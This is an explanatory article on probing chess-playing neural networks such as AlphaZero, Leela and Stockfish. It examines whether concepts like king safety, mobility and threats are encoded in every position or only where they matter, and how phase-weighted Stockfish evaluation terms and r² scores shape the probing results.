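# Whether Game-Playing Networks Encode Concepts in Every Position or Only Where They Matter

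## What does it mean for a network to have a concept in a particular position?

AlphaZero, presented in 2017 by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, follows the same design. Both use a neural network to evaluate positions, while older engines used a formula written by programmers. Stockfish, long the leading engine of the older kind, has also used a small neural network, of a type called NNUE, since version 12.

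Human players describe positions in terms of king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and threats. Nobody gave AlphaZero these concepts, but researchers have found numbers inside the network that track many of them. Most of their measurements are averages over thousands of positions, so they don't show whether the network has the concept of king safety, for example, in every position or only where it affects the choice of move. The question is difficult partly because "having" a concept can mean at least four things, and a network may satisfy one meaning but not another in the same position.

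### From the board to a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the AlphaZero network as a single function:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p lists a probability for each move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's policy head produces p, and its value head produces v.

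*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network processes a position. The input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of them mark where the pieces of one type and colour stand, either now or at one of the seven preceding half-moves. The others hold information such as castling rights and the side to move. The input then passes through twenty blocks. Each block applies filters to three-by-three patches of the board, adds the results to the numbers it received, and sets any negative sums to zero. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, which are the activations of that layer. Because the filters are local, the network needs several blocks to work out a bishop's reach along a long diagonal. A statement about what the activations contain therefore has to specify a layer as well as a position.

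The two heads are enough to pick a move, but AlphaZero adds a search. Each simulation starts from the actual position and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that the policy head rates as probable, that have led to good values so far and that earlier simulations seldom tried. After several hundred simulations (800 in the training games of McGrath and colleagues), the program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited it. Training then adjusts the network so that p comes closer to those visit counts and v to the final result of the game. King safety is not part of this objective, so if the network represents it, that is because doing so helped with one of the two predictions.

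The full engine therefore runs the network hundreds of times to choose one move, each time on a different board. McGrath and colleagues study a single pass through the network, without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) does the same. The Leela network it examines has the same two kinds of output but is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

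### Concepts, probes and r²

A concept in this research is a function c that gives each position a number or a yes/no value. In a simple example from McGrath and colleagues, the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of their other concepts come from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, whose formulas for king safety and threats are much more complex.

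Under this definition, a concept has a value in every position, including those where no player would think about it. Anyone can compute that value from the board, so the input always contains the information, and no later layer can add to it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image and a scrambled copy of it, which hold the same information although only one is easy to look at. The question for researchers is therefore whether some layer holds the information in a form that a very simple model can read, not whether the network contains it at all.

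That reader is the probe, a small model that predicts the concept from one layer's activations. The usual choice is linear:

ĉ(s) = w · z(s) + b

The vector z(s) holds the activations for position s, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant and ĉ(s) is the probe's reading. McGrath and colleagues fitted w and b on 100,000 positions from human games by minimising the average squared error, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. They kept the probe weak on purpose, so that it would pick up structure in the network and not learn chess for itself. They then scored it on 30,000 positions that had played no part in the fitting:

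r² = 1 − Σ (c(s) − ĉ(s))² / Σ (c(s) − c̄)²

Both sums run over the test positions, and c̄ is the concept's average value over those positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts, researchers report accuracy instead. A concept is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it on positions outside the training set, though there is no agreed minimum score.

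The formula makes r² a property of a set of positions. With one test position, c̄ equals c(s), so the denominator is zero and r² is undefined. With several, r² depends on which positions are chosen. Suppose a measure of king danger is 3 and 5 in two middlegames and 0 in two endings, and a probe outputs 4 for both middlegames and 0 for both endings. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 18, so r² is about 0.89. For the two middlegames alone, both sums are 2, so r² is 0. The probe only distinguishes middlegames from endings, so its high score over all four positions, though correct, doesn't show that it can measure king danger in either middlegame.

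### Four claims

Someone who says that king danger is "present" in the network for a given position may be making any of these claims:

1. The concept applies: the board contains the kind of situation that the concept describes.
2. The concept is decodable over some set of positions to which this one belongs.
3. A feature for the concept is active in this position.
4. The network uses the concept in this position.

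A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some property of the position. One way to look for features is with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes this method for chess and Othello models, where the weights are never negative and most are zero on any one input. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a labelled concept. It also gives each feature a weight in each individual position, which r² cannot do.

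A feature's label still depends on the inputs used to choose it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a unit in a language model for which the most strongly activating sentences in one collection were all questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same unit responded most to historical events. A unit labelled "exposed king" from middlegames alone could likewise respond to something else in endgames.

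A network uses a concept in a position if changing the concept's representation there changes the move or the evaluation. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela in this way, but for future moves rather than concepts such as king safety. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy of the board, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. When that square was the destination of the player's second move from that position, the change at the tenth layer cut the odds of the correct move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. They chose hard tactical puzzles and state that they do not claim look-ahead in every position.

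Being able to decode a concept from a network does not show whether the network uses it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, probed Stockfish's network for whether only one side has a pair of bishops, and likewise for knights. The probes did about equally well on both. But retraining the network without positions where only one side has a pair of bishops lowered its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by 21.7 points, while removing the equivalent knight positions lowered it by only 10.0. These drops measure what a concept contributes over thousands of games, so they cannot show whether the network uses it in a particular position.

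Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) come closer, because they kept the boards fixed while changing the rating setting of Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. Linear probes for 172 yes/no concepts were right about 96% of the time on average at every rating setting. On positions selected because the predicted move improves with rating, the share of best moves rose from 14% at the lowest settings to 89% at 1800–1999. The rating setting therefore changes Maia-2's predicted moves, but not whether a linear probe can find these concepts.

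A network can also use a concept to a greater or lesser degree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a Leela puzzle in which cutting one link that carries information about a future move lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The information had an effect, but on a move that Leela would not have played anyway.

### An exposed king and a pawn ending

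Let king danger be the number of Black pieces, excluding pawns and the king, that attack at least one square next to White's king. This is far cruder than any engine's formula, but it is enough for this example. In the first position, a middlegame, White's king stands on g1 with no pawns in front of it. Black has a queen on h4, a rook on f8 and a bishop on b7, all with open lines towards the king, so king danger is 3. The second position is an ending with only kings and a few pawns on the far side of the board, so king danger is 0.

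The concept applies in the middlegame. In the ending, the function still returns a number, but that number can't vary because Black has no piece to attack with. We can establish this from knowledge of chess, without examining the network.

Suppose a probe for king danger reaches an r² of 0.8 on a large test set that includes both boards. King danger is then decodable over that set, but the r² doesn't measure how accurate the probe is on either board. The probe might read 2.8 for the middlegame and 0.1 for the ending. Those readings are encouraging, but a probe with large errors elsewhere could be close on these two by luck.

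We can observe a feature's activation in each position separately. A feature for king danger, for example, might be strongly active in the middlegame and inactive in the endgame.

To test whether a network uses the concept of king danger in the middlegame, a researcher would reduce the network's representation of it. If the policy head then moves probability from a defensive move to the capture of a distant pawn, the network was using the concept. In the ending, the researcher would increase the representation instead. Chess teachers tell their pupils to bring the king to the centre once the heavy pieces have gone, because it is no longer in danger there. If the policy head gives more probability to keeping the king at home after the increase, the network had been using the fact that the danger was zero, so a concept can affect play even where the thing it measures is absent.

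Such a test is difficult to carry out. McGrath and colleagues warn that altering activations may put a network into states that no real position produces, and that its output may then be incoherent. A network altered to represent high king danger in a pawn ending could well be in such a state.

### Zero danger and no representation

If a layer contained no information about king danger or anything correlated with it, a probe could do no better than output the average over its training positions, perhaps 1.2, for every board. It would output 1.2 in the ending, where the correct value is zero. To output zero there, the probe needs activations whose weighted sum cancels the constant b. Zeros in the right positions are therefore evidence that the layer contains such information, just as a correct 3 is.

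But suppose the network has a feature that activates only when enemy pieces threaten the king, and the probe has learned to read inactivity as zero. The probe will then be right about every pawn ending, whether the network has in some sense computed that the king is safe or has computed nothing about the king. Telling these apart would require adding a threat, such as a Black queen, to see whether the feature activates, but the position would then no longer be a pawn ending.

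### Two rival pictures

One view is that the network encodes a concept in every position. It applies the same weights to every board, whether or not the output will matter, so there is no obvious mechanism that would stop it from computing king danger. If so, a single direction in the activations should give the right value in all positions. A probe fitted on middlegames should work on endings without refitting, even where the concept has no effect on the move. Later layers may still ignore the value in some positions, even though earlier layers always compute it.

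On the other view, the network encodes the concept only where it is relevant. Training rewards good moves and good forecasts of the result, so it does not favor using any of the 16,384 activations to encode a concept where doing so improves neither. In those positions, the activations should stop varying with the concept or should track something else. A probe should fail there, and so should a new one fitted to those positions. Some parts of these networks do change function as the game progresses. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows one component of a Leela transformer that links squares by many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly by king moves late in it. This changes how information travels across the board, but it does not show that the network stops encoding any concept.

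Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that keep their meaning across all inputs from directions that have a consistent meaning only within one region of them. This allows a case between the two, in which a chess network encodes king danger in every phase of the game but along a different direction in each. A probe fitted to middlegames would then fail in endgames, while one refitted to endgames would succeed. A study that doesn't refit its probes could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't encode king danger in endgames.

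We cannot use king danger, as defined above, to decide between the two pictures in pawn endings, because its value there is always zero and both pictures allow a correct zero. A better test needs a concept that keeps varying after it stops mattering. The number of pawns directly in front of the king nearly qualifies, because it differs between pawn endings even though no queen or rook is left to exploit a gap, but it could matter again if a pawn promotes to a queen. The test also needs a measure of relevance that does not depend on the probe. Otherwise, a defender of the selective picture could call the concept irrelevant wherever the probe failed, and no result would count against that picture.

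## How do the definitions of king safety, mobility and threats change with the position?

Stockfish's programmers wrote functions for king safety, mobility and threats long before the engine had a neural network, and the main probing studies of chess use them. McGrath and colleagues chose the functions from Stockfish 8 so that they could relate their results to earlier observations about that version. They also wrote another 116 concepts themselves.

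The functions borrowed from Stockfish score the same feature of a position differently as pieces leave the board. A probe may therefore do better in middlegames than in endgames because the definition of the concept has changed, even if the network processes both phases the same way.

### What the terms count

The hand-written evaluation is a sum of about a dozen terms, most of which compare a score for White with a score for Black. The details below come from the version 12 source code distributed with Debian, a free operating system. They show how the terms work, but the programmers retuned the evaluation from version to version, so the numbers may differ from those behind the AlphaZero results.

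Mobility is the number of squares that each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks, excluding squares that an enemy pawn controls or that the side's own king, queen or blocked pawns occupy. A table converts this number into points. In the middlegame, a bishop with a mobility of zero scores −48 points, and one with a mobility of thirteen scores 98.

The threats term rewards existing attacks and those one move away, such as a knight attacking a rook, or a pawn that could advance and attack a piece. It doesn't search for combinations. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) looked at positions where the hand-written evaluation of version 14.1 and the engine's neural network favoured opposite sides. They concluded that the network was better at judging threats that take several moves to materialise, including forks and mating attacks.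 The network may therefore encode a broader concept of threats than the threats term measures.

King safety is the most elaborate of these terms. It starts from the pawns that shelter the king and the enemy pawns advancing on it. The code then adds up a danger total from weak squares, nearby attackers and possible checks. A rook that can give a safe check on the next move adds 1,084 to this total, or 1,897 if more than one square allows such a check. The total is in intermediate units, which the code later converts into points.

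A detailed definition can still be inaccurate. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the hand-written evaluation often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. They also estimated that king safety contributed 0.086 to the r² in explaining the hand-written evaluation, but only 0.019 in explaining the network's. They think the network has found a better way to evaluate king safety. If so, a probe for Stockfish's hand-written definition could fail on a network that evaluates king safety well.

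According to the Chess Programming Wiki's entry *Space*, Stockfish's space term counts only the safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, from the second rank to the fourth, and counts a square twice if it lies behind one of the side's own pawns. The passed-pawn term gives a bonus for each pawn that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting, and the bonus grows as the pawn advances.

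### Two values for every term

Almost every bonus and penalty in this code is a pair of numbers, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. The following pairs are from version 12:

| What is on the board | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---:|---:|
| A rook with no safe squares | −60 | −78 |
| A rook with fourteen safe squares | 62 | 172 |
| A knight or bishop attacks a queen | 79 | 162 |
| A safe pawn attacks a piece | 173 | 94 |
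| A pawn can advance to attack a piece | 48 | 39 |
| A king attacks a weak piece or pawn | 24 | 89 |
| A passed pawn on the fourth rank | 17 | 39 |
| A passed pawn on the seventh rank | 277 | 260 |
| A king on a side of the board without pawns | −17 | −95 |

The engine adds up the middlegame numbers and the endgame numbers separately, then mixes the two sums. For a concept c and a position s, the phase-weighted value is

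c_ph(s) = w(s) · c_mg(s) + (1 − w(s)) · c_eg(s)

Here c_mg and c_eg are the middlegame and endgame values, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the material left, not counting pawns. The weight is 1 when that material is above an upper limit, 0 when it is below a lower limit, and varies linearly in between.

Versions of Stockfish before and after Stockfish 8 also mix the two values. *Stockfish DD* (2015), a commentary on an earlier version's code from the official site of the Japanese shogi engine YaneuraOu, describes scores that hold both values and a mixture that follows the progress of the game. Pálsson and Björnsson describe the same scheme in version 14.1. The scheme is a design choice that board games don't require. According to the commentary, hardly any shogi program has done well with separate opening and endgame values, and its author doesn't know why.

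Suppose White's king safety scores −80 with the middlegame numbers and −10 with the endgame numbers. With most of the pieces on the board, w is 1 and the phase-weighted value is −80. When w is 0.5, the value is 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × (−10) = −45, and when w is 0, it is −10. The value can change this way even if nothing about the king does. In a real game, an exchange of pieces would usually also reduce the middlegame penalty, since there would be fewer attackers, so the phase-weighted penalty would shrink for two reasons.

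Changing the mixture can reverse which side is ahead in threats, even when the threats themselves stay the same. Suppose White can advance a pawn to attack a piece, Black's king attacks a weak white pawn, and the threats term contains nothing else. White's advantage in threats is 48 − 24 = 24 with the middlegame numbers and 39 − 89 = −50 with the endgame numbers. At equal weights it is −13. White is ahead when the middlegame weight w is above about two thirds and behind when it is lower.

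### How to read mg, eg and ph

McGrath and colleagues give each concept a three-part name. In `threats_t_mg`, `threats` is the term, `t` means the total (White's value minus Black's), and `mg` means the middlegame value. The second part can also be `w` or `b`, for White or Black alone, and the third can be `eg`, for the endgame value, or `ph`, for the phase-weighted mixture.

The `mg` in `threats_t_mg` refers to the middlegame weights in the formula, not to the positions sampled. The paper's description of `threats_w_mg` as White's threats during the middle game makes this easy to misread. McGrath and colleagues computed the concept values for every position in 100,000 games, removed the duplicates and drew their training and test positions at random from the rest. A rook ending in that sample therefore has a value for `threats_t_mg`, and an opening position has one for `threats_t_eg`.

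If a probe predicts `king_safety_t_mg` more accurately than `king_safety_t_eg`, it has predicted one formula better than another across the same mixture of openings, middlegames and endgames. This doesn't show that the network represents king safety better in middlegames. To test that, a researcher has to select middlegame boards, whichever of the three labels the concept has.

The paper concentrates on the phase-weighted totals because Stockfish's evaluation uses them. These totals suit the question of whether AlphaZero shares the engine's concepts, but they make phases harder to compare because the phase is part of the concept itself. Pálsson and Björnsson also probe for the phase-weighted values and say in a footnote that the weighting is unimportant for their purposes, though it matters a good deal when comparing phases.

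### Terms that must be zero

Some terms are zero in certain positions because of how the programmers wrote them. In an ending with only kings and pawns, mobility is exactly zero because its table covers only knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The four terms for those pieces are zero too. Threats can still be nonzero, since a king can attack a weak pawn, and so can king safety. Unlike the cruder king danger in the earlier example, Stockfish's version would still penalize a king for standing on a side of the board without pawns, and the penalty would be far larger than in a middlegame.

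The queens term is zero on most boards that have queens. In version 12 it consists only of a penalty, worth 56 points in the middlegame and 15 in the endgame, which applies when an enemy rook or bishop is lined up with the queen and a single piece stands between them. The term therefore doesn't measure how well the queens are placed overall.

The code skips the space calculation when too little material remains. Version 12 sets the limit at 12,222 in the engine's units, and exchanging queens is enough to fall below it. The concept therefore returns zero in a queenless middlegame, even if White has a large spatial advantage. The check is older than version 12. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180808-1558* (2018) records an August 2018 change that moved it to the start of the function to avoid preparing numbers that would not be used.

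Some pairs also have a zero in only one half. Version 12 gives 16 points in the middlegame and none in the endgame to a rook aimed through other pieces at the area around the enemy king. It gives a rook that attacks an enemy rook nothing in the middlegame and 39 points in the endgame. These bonuses gradually appear or disappear as w changes.

Each total is White's value minus Black's, so it is zero when the two are equal. All the totals are zero in the starting position, where the armies mirror each other. The king-safety total is also about zero in a middlegame where both kings are equally exposed, which gives the probe the same target as a quiet position where both kings are safe. To tell these two positions apart, a researcher would have to probe for White's and Black's values separately.

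### What this does to a probe's score

In a test set made up only of pawn endings, r² for mobility is undefined because the true value is always zero. In a large mixed set, these endings barely affect r². The totals average close to zero over many games, so a position whose true and predicted values are both zero adds almost nothing to either sum in the formula. The score depends mostly on positions where the concept takes large values. If a term has larger values in the middlegame than in the endgame, those are mainly positions with many pieces, so a high r² over all positions shows little about the endings.

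Splitting the test set by phase can also lower a probe's r² in endgames when its error is the same size as in middlegames. Suppose phase-weighted king safety has a standard deviation of 40 points in middlegames and 5 in endgames, and a probe has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5 points in both. Its r² is 1 − 25/1600, or about 0.98, in middlegames and 1 − 25/25 = 0 in endgames. This difference comes entirely from the smaller numbers the programmers assigned to endgames, and the network need not have changed.

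The mixing formula can also make c_ph hard for a linear probe to read. Suppose a layer holds c_mg, c_eg and w separately, each easy to read. A linear probe can add multiples of them, but c_ph requires multiplying w by the other two. In the example above, raising w from 0 to 1 changes the correct answer from −10 to −80, so the probe would have to subtract 70 for that change. It would then also subtract 70 on a board where both king-safety values are zero, although the change in w should make no difference there. The probe must get some of these boards wrong unless the network has already done the multiplication.

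Among positions with similar amounts of material, w is nearly constant, so c_ph is nearly a fixed blend of c_mg and c_eg and the difficulty disappears. A probe trained only on endgames could therefore outperform one trained on all positions, even if the network represents king safety the same way throughout the game.

At least part of any difference between phases may therefore come from the definitions used to measure the concepts. But networks also weigh things differently as the game goes on. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated piece values by phase from the outputs of both the hand-written evaluation and Stockfish's network, and in both, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the game progressed. The programmers used two sets of numbers to try to capture a real change in chess, which a network may also have learned.

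To keep the definition fixed across phases, researchers can probe for `king_safety_t_mg` in both, since that function applies the same weights to every board. They can also use concepts whose definitions don't depend on phase, such as the bishop pair, a pin or a doubled pawn. The frequency and spread of these concepts may still differ between phases, but a gap in a probe's accuracy could no longer come from a change in the formula.

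## What did the AlphaZero probes find across all positions?

In a study released as a preprint in 2021 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to investigate which human concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero, in which layers, and from what point in training. For each concept, they report one score per layer and stage of training, and each score covers openings, middlegames and endgames together. We therefore learn more about which concepts can be decoded than about the positions in which they can be. The main exception is an analysis of one probe's largest errors.

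### The sample and the probes

McGrath and colleagues took the positions from 100,000 games picked at random from the ChessBase archive of human games. They chose these over AlphaZero's own games because the network's style changes during training, so a probe's score could rise just because the positions had changed. They used another 30,000 positions, separate from the training and test sets, to choose each probe's settings.

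The mix of game phases in this sample is a side effect of removing duplicates and of how long the games lasted. The team removed duplicate positions, so the starting position appears only once, even though nearly every game begins there. Positions from popular opening lines also appear only once each, which makes early openings rarer in the sample than in the games. Long games contribute more positions than short ones, and the number of endgame positions depends on how long players continued before resigning.

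The team trained AlphaZero's network for a million steps, saving copies along the way. For every concept, saved copy and block (of which there are 20) they fitted a new probe. For concepts with numerical values, they minimised

(1/N) Σ (c(s) − ĉ(s))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first term is the average squared error over the N training positions, and the second is the penalty on the weights, which here include the constant b. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The team tried values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and kept the one that did best on positions set aside for choosing λ. Without the penalty, a probe with more than 16,000 weights could fit chance patterns in its training set.

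For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so the smallest training set had only 50,363 positions. They then rescaled the accuracy:

score = 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), which aims to replicate the study on Leela's networks, also corrects probe accuracy for guessing.

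Because of this balance, each yes/no score is a lower limit on the probe's accuracy both where the concept is present and where it is absent. For example, a probe that is right on 95% of a balanced test set scores 0.9. Even if all its errors fell on positions that have the concept, it would still be right on 90% of those. An r² gives no such limit for any group of positions, so it is less informative for our question.

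### Baselines and confounders

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what AlphaZero learned, so the study includes three baselines. The first fits the probe to the raw input. The second uses a network with random weights, because even an untrained block spreads the board over many more numbers, which gives the probe more inputs. The third keeps the activations but replaces the concept with random numbers, and it scores zero everywhere. (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the game Hex, scrambles the boards instead.) Most concepts score low on the first two baselines and much higher in the trained network, so training must have made them easier for a probe to read.

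The baselines don't rule out confounders, which are other properties that tend to accompany the concept in the sampled positions. McGrath and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. One plausible confounder is the expected result of the game. Players with more mobile pieces win more often, and AlphaZero learns to predict who will win, so a probe could estimate the difference in mobility partly from that prediction. It would beat all three baselines, because neither the raw input nor an untrained network contains such a prediction in a form the probe could use. The probe would be wrong in positions where the side with less mobility is winning, but its r² could still be fairly high if those positions are uncommon.

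### High scores and low ones

The r² for Stockfish's total score is very low early in training, begins to climb substantially only after 16,000 steps and levels off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it rises above 0.75 after ten blocks. Scores for many other concepts also stay low until about 32,000 steps. After that, they increase quickly over the first blocks and usually stop increasing by block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks are choosing moves or computing things outside their list of concepts. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results.

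The figure for the total score doesn't apply to the individual terms that make it up. Material is one of those terms, and an extra rook usually outweighs any difference in mobility or king safety. A probe that predicted the material balance well but little else could still predict the total accurately, especially in a sample of human games, where one side is often far ahead.

The probes score lower on threats, which is surprising because they are very accurate on two particular threats: whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen, and whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if allowed to move. McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations. AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish's programmers, or it may spread the information over too many activations for a probe with few nonzero weights to collect. They think the second is at least part of the answer, because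 the probes score high on particular threats. Those two concepts are also yes/no questions with balanced test sets, so by the argument above, the probes must be right about most boards where the queen can be captured or mate is threatened. We can't conclude the same from the score for threats in general, because that probe might be accurate for attacks on queens and poor for attacks on pawns.

A simple count of material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, shows how the penalty on the probes' weights affects the results. Probes can read either player's total from every layer, and even from the raw input. They can read the difference between the totals only after the network has been trained, although calculating it from the totals takes just a subtraction. The authors conclude that the penalty keeps the probe from using enough of the input to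 work out the difference, and that the trained network stores it more compactly. Each player's total may be easier to read because it falls as the game goes on, so a rough idea of how many pieces are left gives a good estimate. The difference is often close to zero and requires a full count.

Some concepts, most of them about pawns, remain hard to read throughout, and a few score near zero in every layer. The penalty may again be the cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. But one of these concepts, the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as that player's bishop, is defined only when the player has exactly one bishop. If the function returns zero in all other positions, as seems likely, the probe has to predict the pawn count on some boards and zero on the rest. As with the phase-weighted values, a linear probe can't do that unless the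 network has already combined the pawn count with whether the player has exactly one bishop. The probe could therefore fail even if AlphaZero represents the pawns equally well in all these positions. Training and testing a probe only on positions where the player has exactly one bishop would separate this explanation from the others.

### King safety and mobility

McGrath and colleagues plot the results for king safety and mobility. They write that r² for both rises sharply at about 32,000 training steps, as it does for threats. A later study of AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives numbers for all three concepts but uses a different measure. It searches for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, and reports the share of comparisons in which they do. Guessing would be right about half the time.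 The table shows its results for the phase-weighted values at four late layers.

| Concept | Whose value | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| King safety | White | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| King safety | Black | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| King safety | White minus Black | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mobility | White | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mobility | Black | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
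| Mobility | White minus Black | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Threats | White | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Threats | Black | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Threats | White minus Black | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The probes almost always find one player's value more easily than the difference between the two players' values. This may be because AlphaZero represents each side's mobility and king safety more precisely than the differences between the sides. But one side's values also tend to change as pieces leave the board. A direction that only tracked the amount of material could put many pairs of positions in the right order for White's mobility, but it would help little with the difference. The near-perfect scores for one side could therefore come partly from telling middlegames apart from endgames.

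The individual figures also look unstable. White's king safety goes from 0.0 to 1.0 between neighbouring layers, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in the network. The table supports the general gap between one-sided values and differences better than it supports any single entry.

### Why some scores fall in later blocks

In well-trained networks, the probe scores for threats and material imbalance peak in an early block and then drop sharply. (Imbalance is a Stockfish term that rewards combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight.) As AlphaZero gets stronger during training, its activations first become more closely related to Stockfish's threats score, then less closely.

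McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks have either used the information and discarded it, or recoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If encoding is selective, another possibility is that the network computes threats on every board in the early blocks and then keeps them only where they affect the choice of move. This would also lower r² averaged over all positions. The published plots have one value for each block, so to distinguish an even decline from a selective one, a researcher would have to score the same late block's probe separately on positions where a threat decides the best move and on positions where it doesn't.

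### What one score for all positions leaves open

The same difficulty affects every r² in the study. Suppose the test set consists of two groups of positions in which a concept has the same average and spread. The overall r² is then the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by the number of positions in each. If r² is 0.83 in nine tenths of the positions and 0 in the rest, the overall score is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.75, which is also the overall score of a probe with 0.75 in both groups.

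The first probe fits the view that the network encodes the concept only where it is relevant, and the second fits the view that it encodes the concept everywhere. We can't distinguish the two from an overall r² of 0.75. Only a score very close to 1 would help, because it would make a large group of poorly predicted positions unlikely. Even then, almost any pattern could go undetected in positions where the concept hardly varies, such as pawn endings for mobility.

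Low scores are also ambiguous. A score of 0.4 could come from a network that represents the concept vaguely on every board, or from one that represents it precisely on fewer than half of them. The second network might use the concept effectively in the positions where it matters. Ranking concepts by overall score could therefore place a concept that AlphaZero relies on in sharp attacks below one that it tracks only loosely.

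### Where the probe for the total score goes wrong

McGrath and colleagues examined the individual positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. They used activations from block 10 after a million training steps, where the probe is most accurate. For each test position, they squared the difference between the true and predicted scores, then selected the positions whose squared error was above the 99.95th percentile, which is about 15 positions in a test set of 30,000.

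In 12 of them the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's, and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula scores White as a queen down, although the recapture would leave the queens level. The probe's prediction was closer to the score after the recapture, which suggests that AlphaZero's activations already reflect it. The paper attributes the difference to how the two engines search. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, so its formula doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's simulations stop at a fixed depth, which can fall halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next.

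The authors said they hadn't searched for a striking example. This was the first combination of concept, block and training stage they tried, and they didn't adjust the cutoff. The outliers also lie close together when the activations are projected into two dimensions, so the network processes these boards in similar ways. But these dozen positions were chosen because the probe failed on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails when a queen can be taken. That would require collecting all the test-set positions of this kind, including those where the prediction was good.

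The probe fails on a recognisable kind of position, those with a queen under attack, as the selective picture predicts. But the network appears to have evaluated these positions better than the formula did. A researcher who saw only the low r² could easily have concluded that the network had stopped evaluating the board.

Whether rooks or queens of both colours stand on the same open file is a matter of fact, so McGrath and colleagues expect errors on that concept to come from noise, missing information or the penalty on weights. The total score is partly a matter of judgement, so errors there may show that the network and the programmers disagree. King safety is also subjective, so poor predictions of it in endgames could mean that AlphaZero no longer represents the king's exposure, or that it judges the exposure differently.

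### Should we change the concept where the probe fails?

McGrath and colleagues propose that when a probe predicts a concept well on only some positions, researchers should refine the concept. The queen captures show why this is attractive. Stockfish's score for a half-finished exchange is a poor target, since no chess player would judge the position by it. Researchers could instead use the score after all immediate captures have been played. If the probe's errors then disappeared, we would know more precisely what the network represents.

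However, using the proposal without restraint would prevent researchers from discovering that a network encodes a concept only in some positions. For example, if a probe for king safety worked only while the queens were on the board, a researcher could redefine king safety as the danger from attacks that involve a queen, with a value of zero in all other positions. A probe for the new concept might score well everywhere, but the definition would hide the most interesting finding, which is that the network stops tracking the king's pawn cover once the queens are gone.

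The first section described the opposite temptation, to call a concept irrelevant wherever its probe fails. The remedy is much the same in both cases. The new definition needs a justification from chess, as the completed exchange has, and not only from the probe's errors. Researchers should also settle the definition before testing it on positions that weren't used to come up with it, and keep reporting how the old concept did on the positions where it failed.

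### From concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation

Probes show what can be read from the activations. To relate the concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and tried to predict the value head directly from the concepts:

v̂(s) = tanh(w · c(s) + b)

Here c(s) is a list of concept values for the position, w contains one weight for each concept, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. AlphaZero's value head also ends with tanh. The weights minimise the average absolute difference between v̂ and the network's evaluation over 100,000 positions.

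For the first version, the concepts were the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The team used only positions where at least one difference wasn't zero. When all five are zero, the formula returns tanh(b) whatever the weights are, so the position contains no information about piece values. After about 128,000 training steps, with the pawn set to 1, the other weights approached the values beginners learn.

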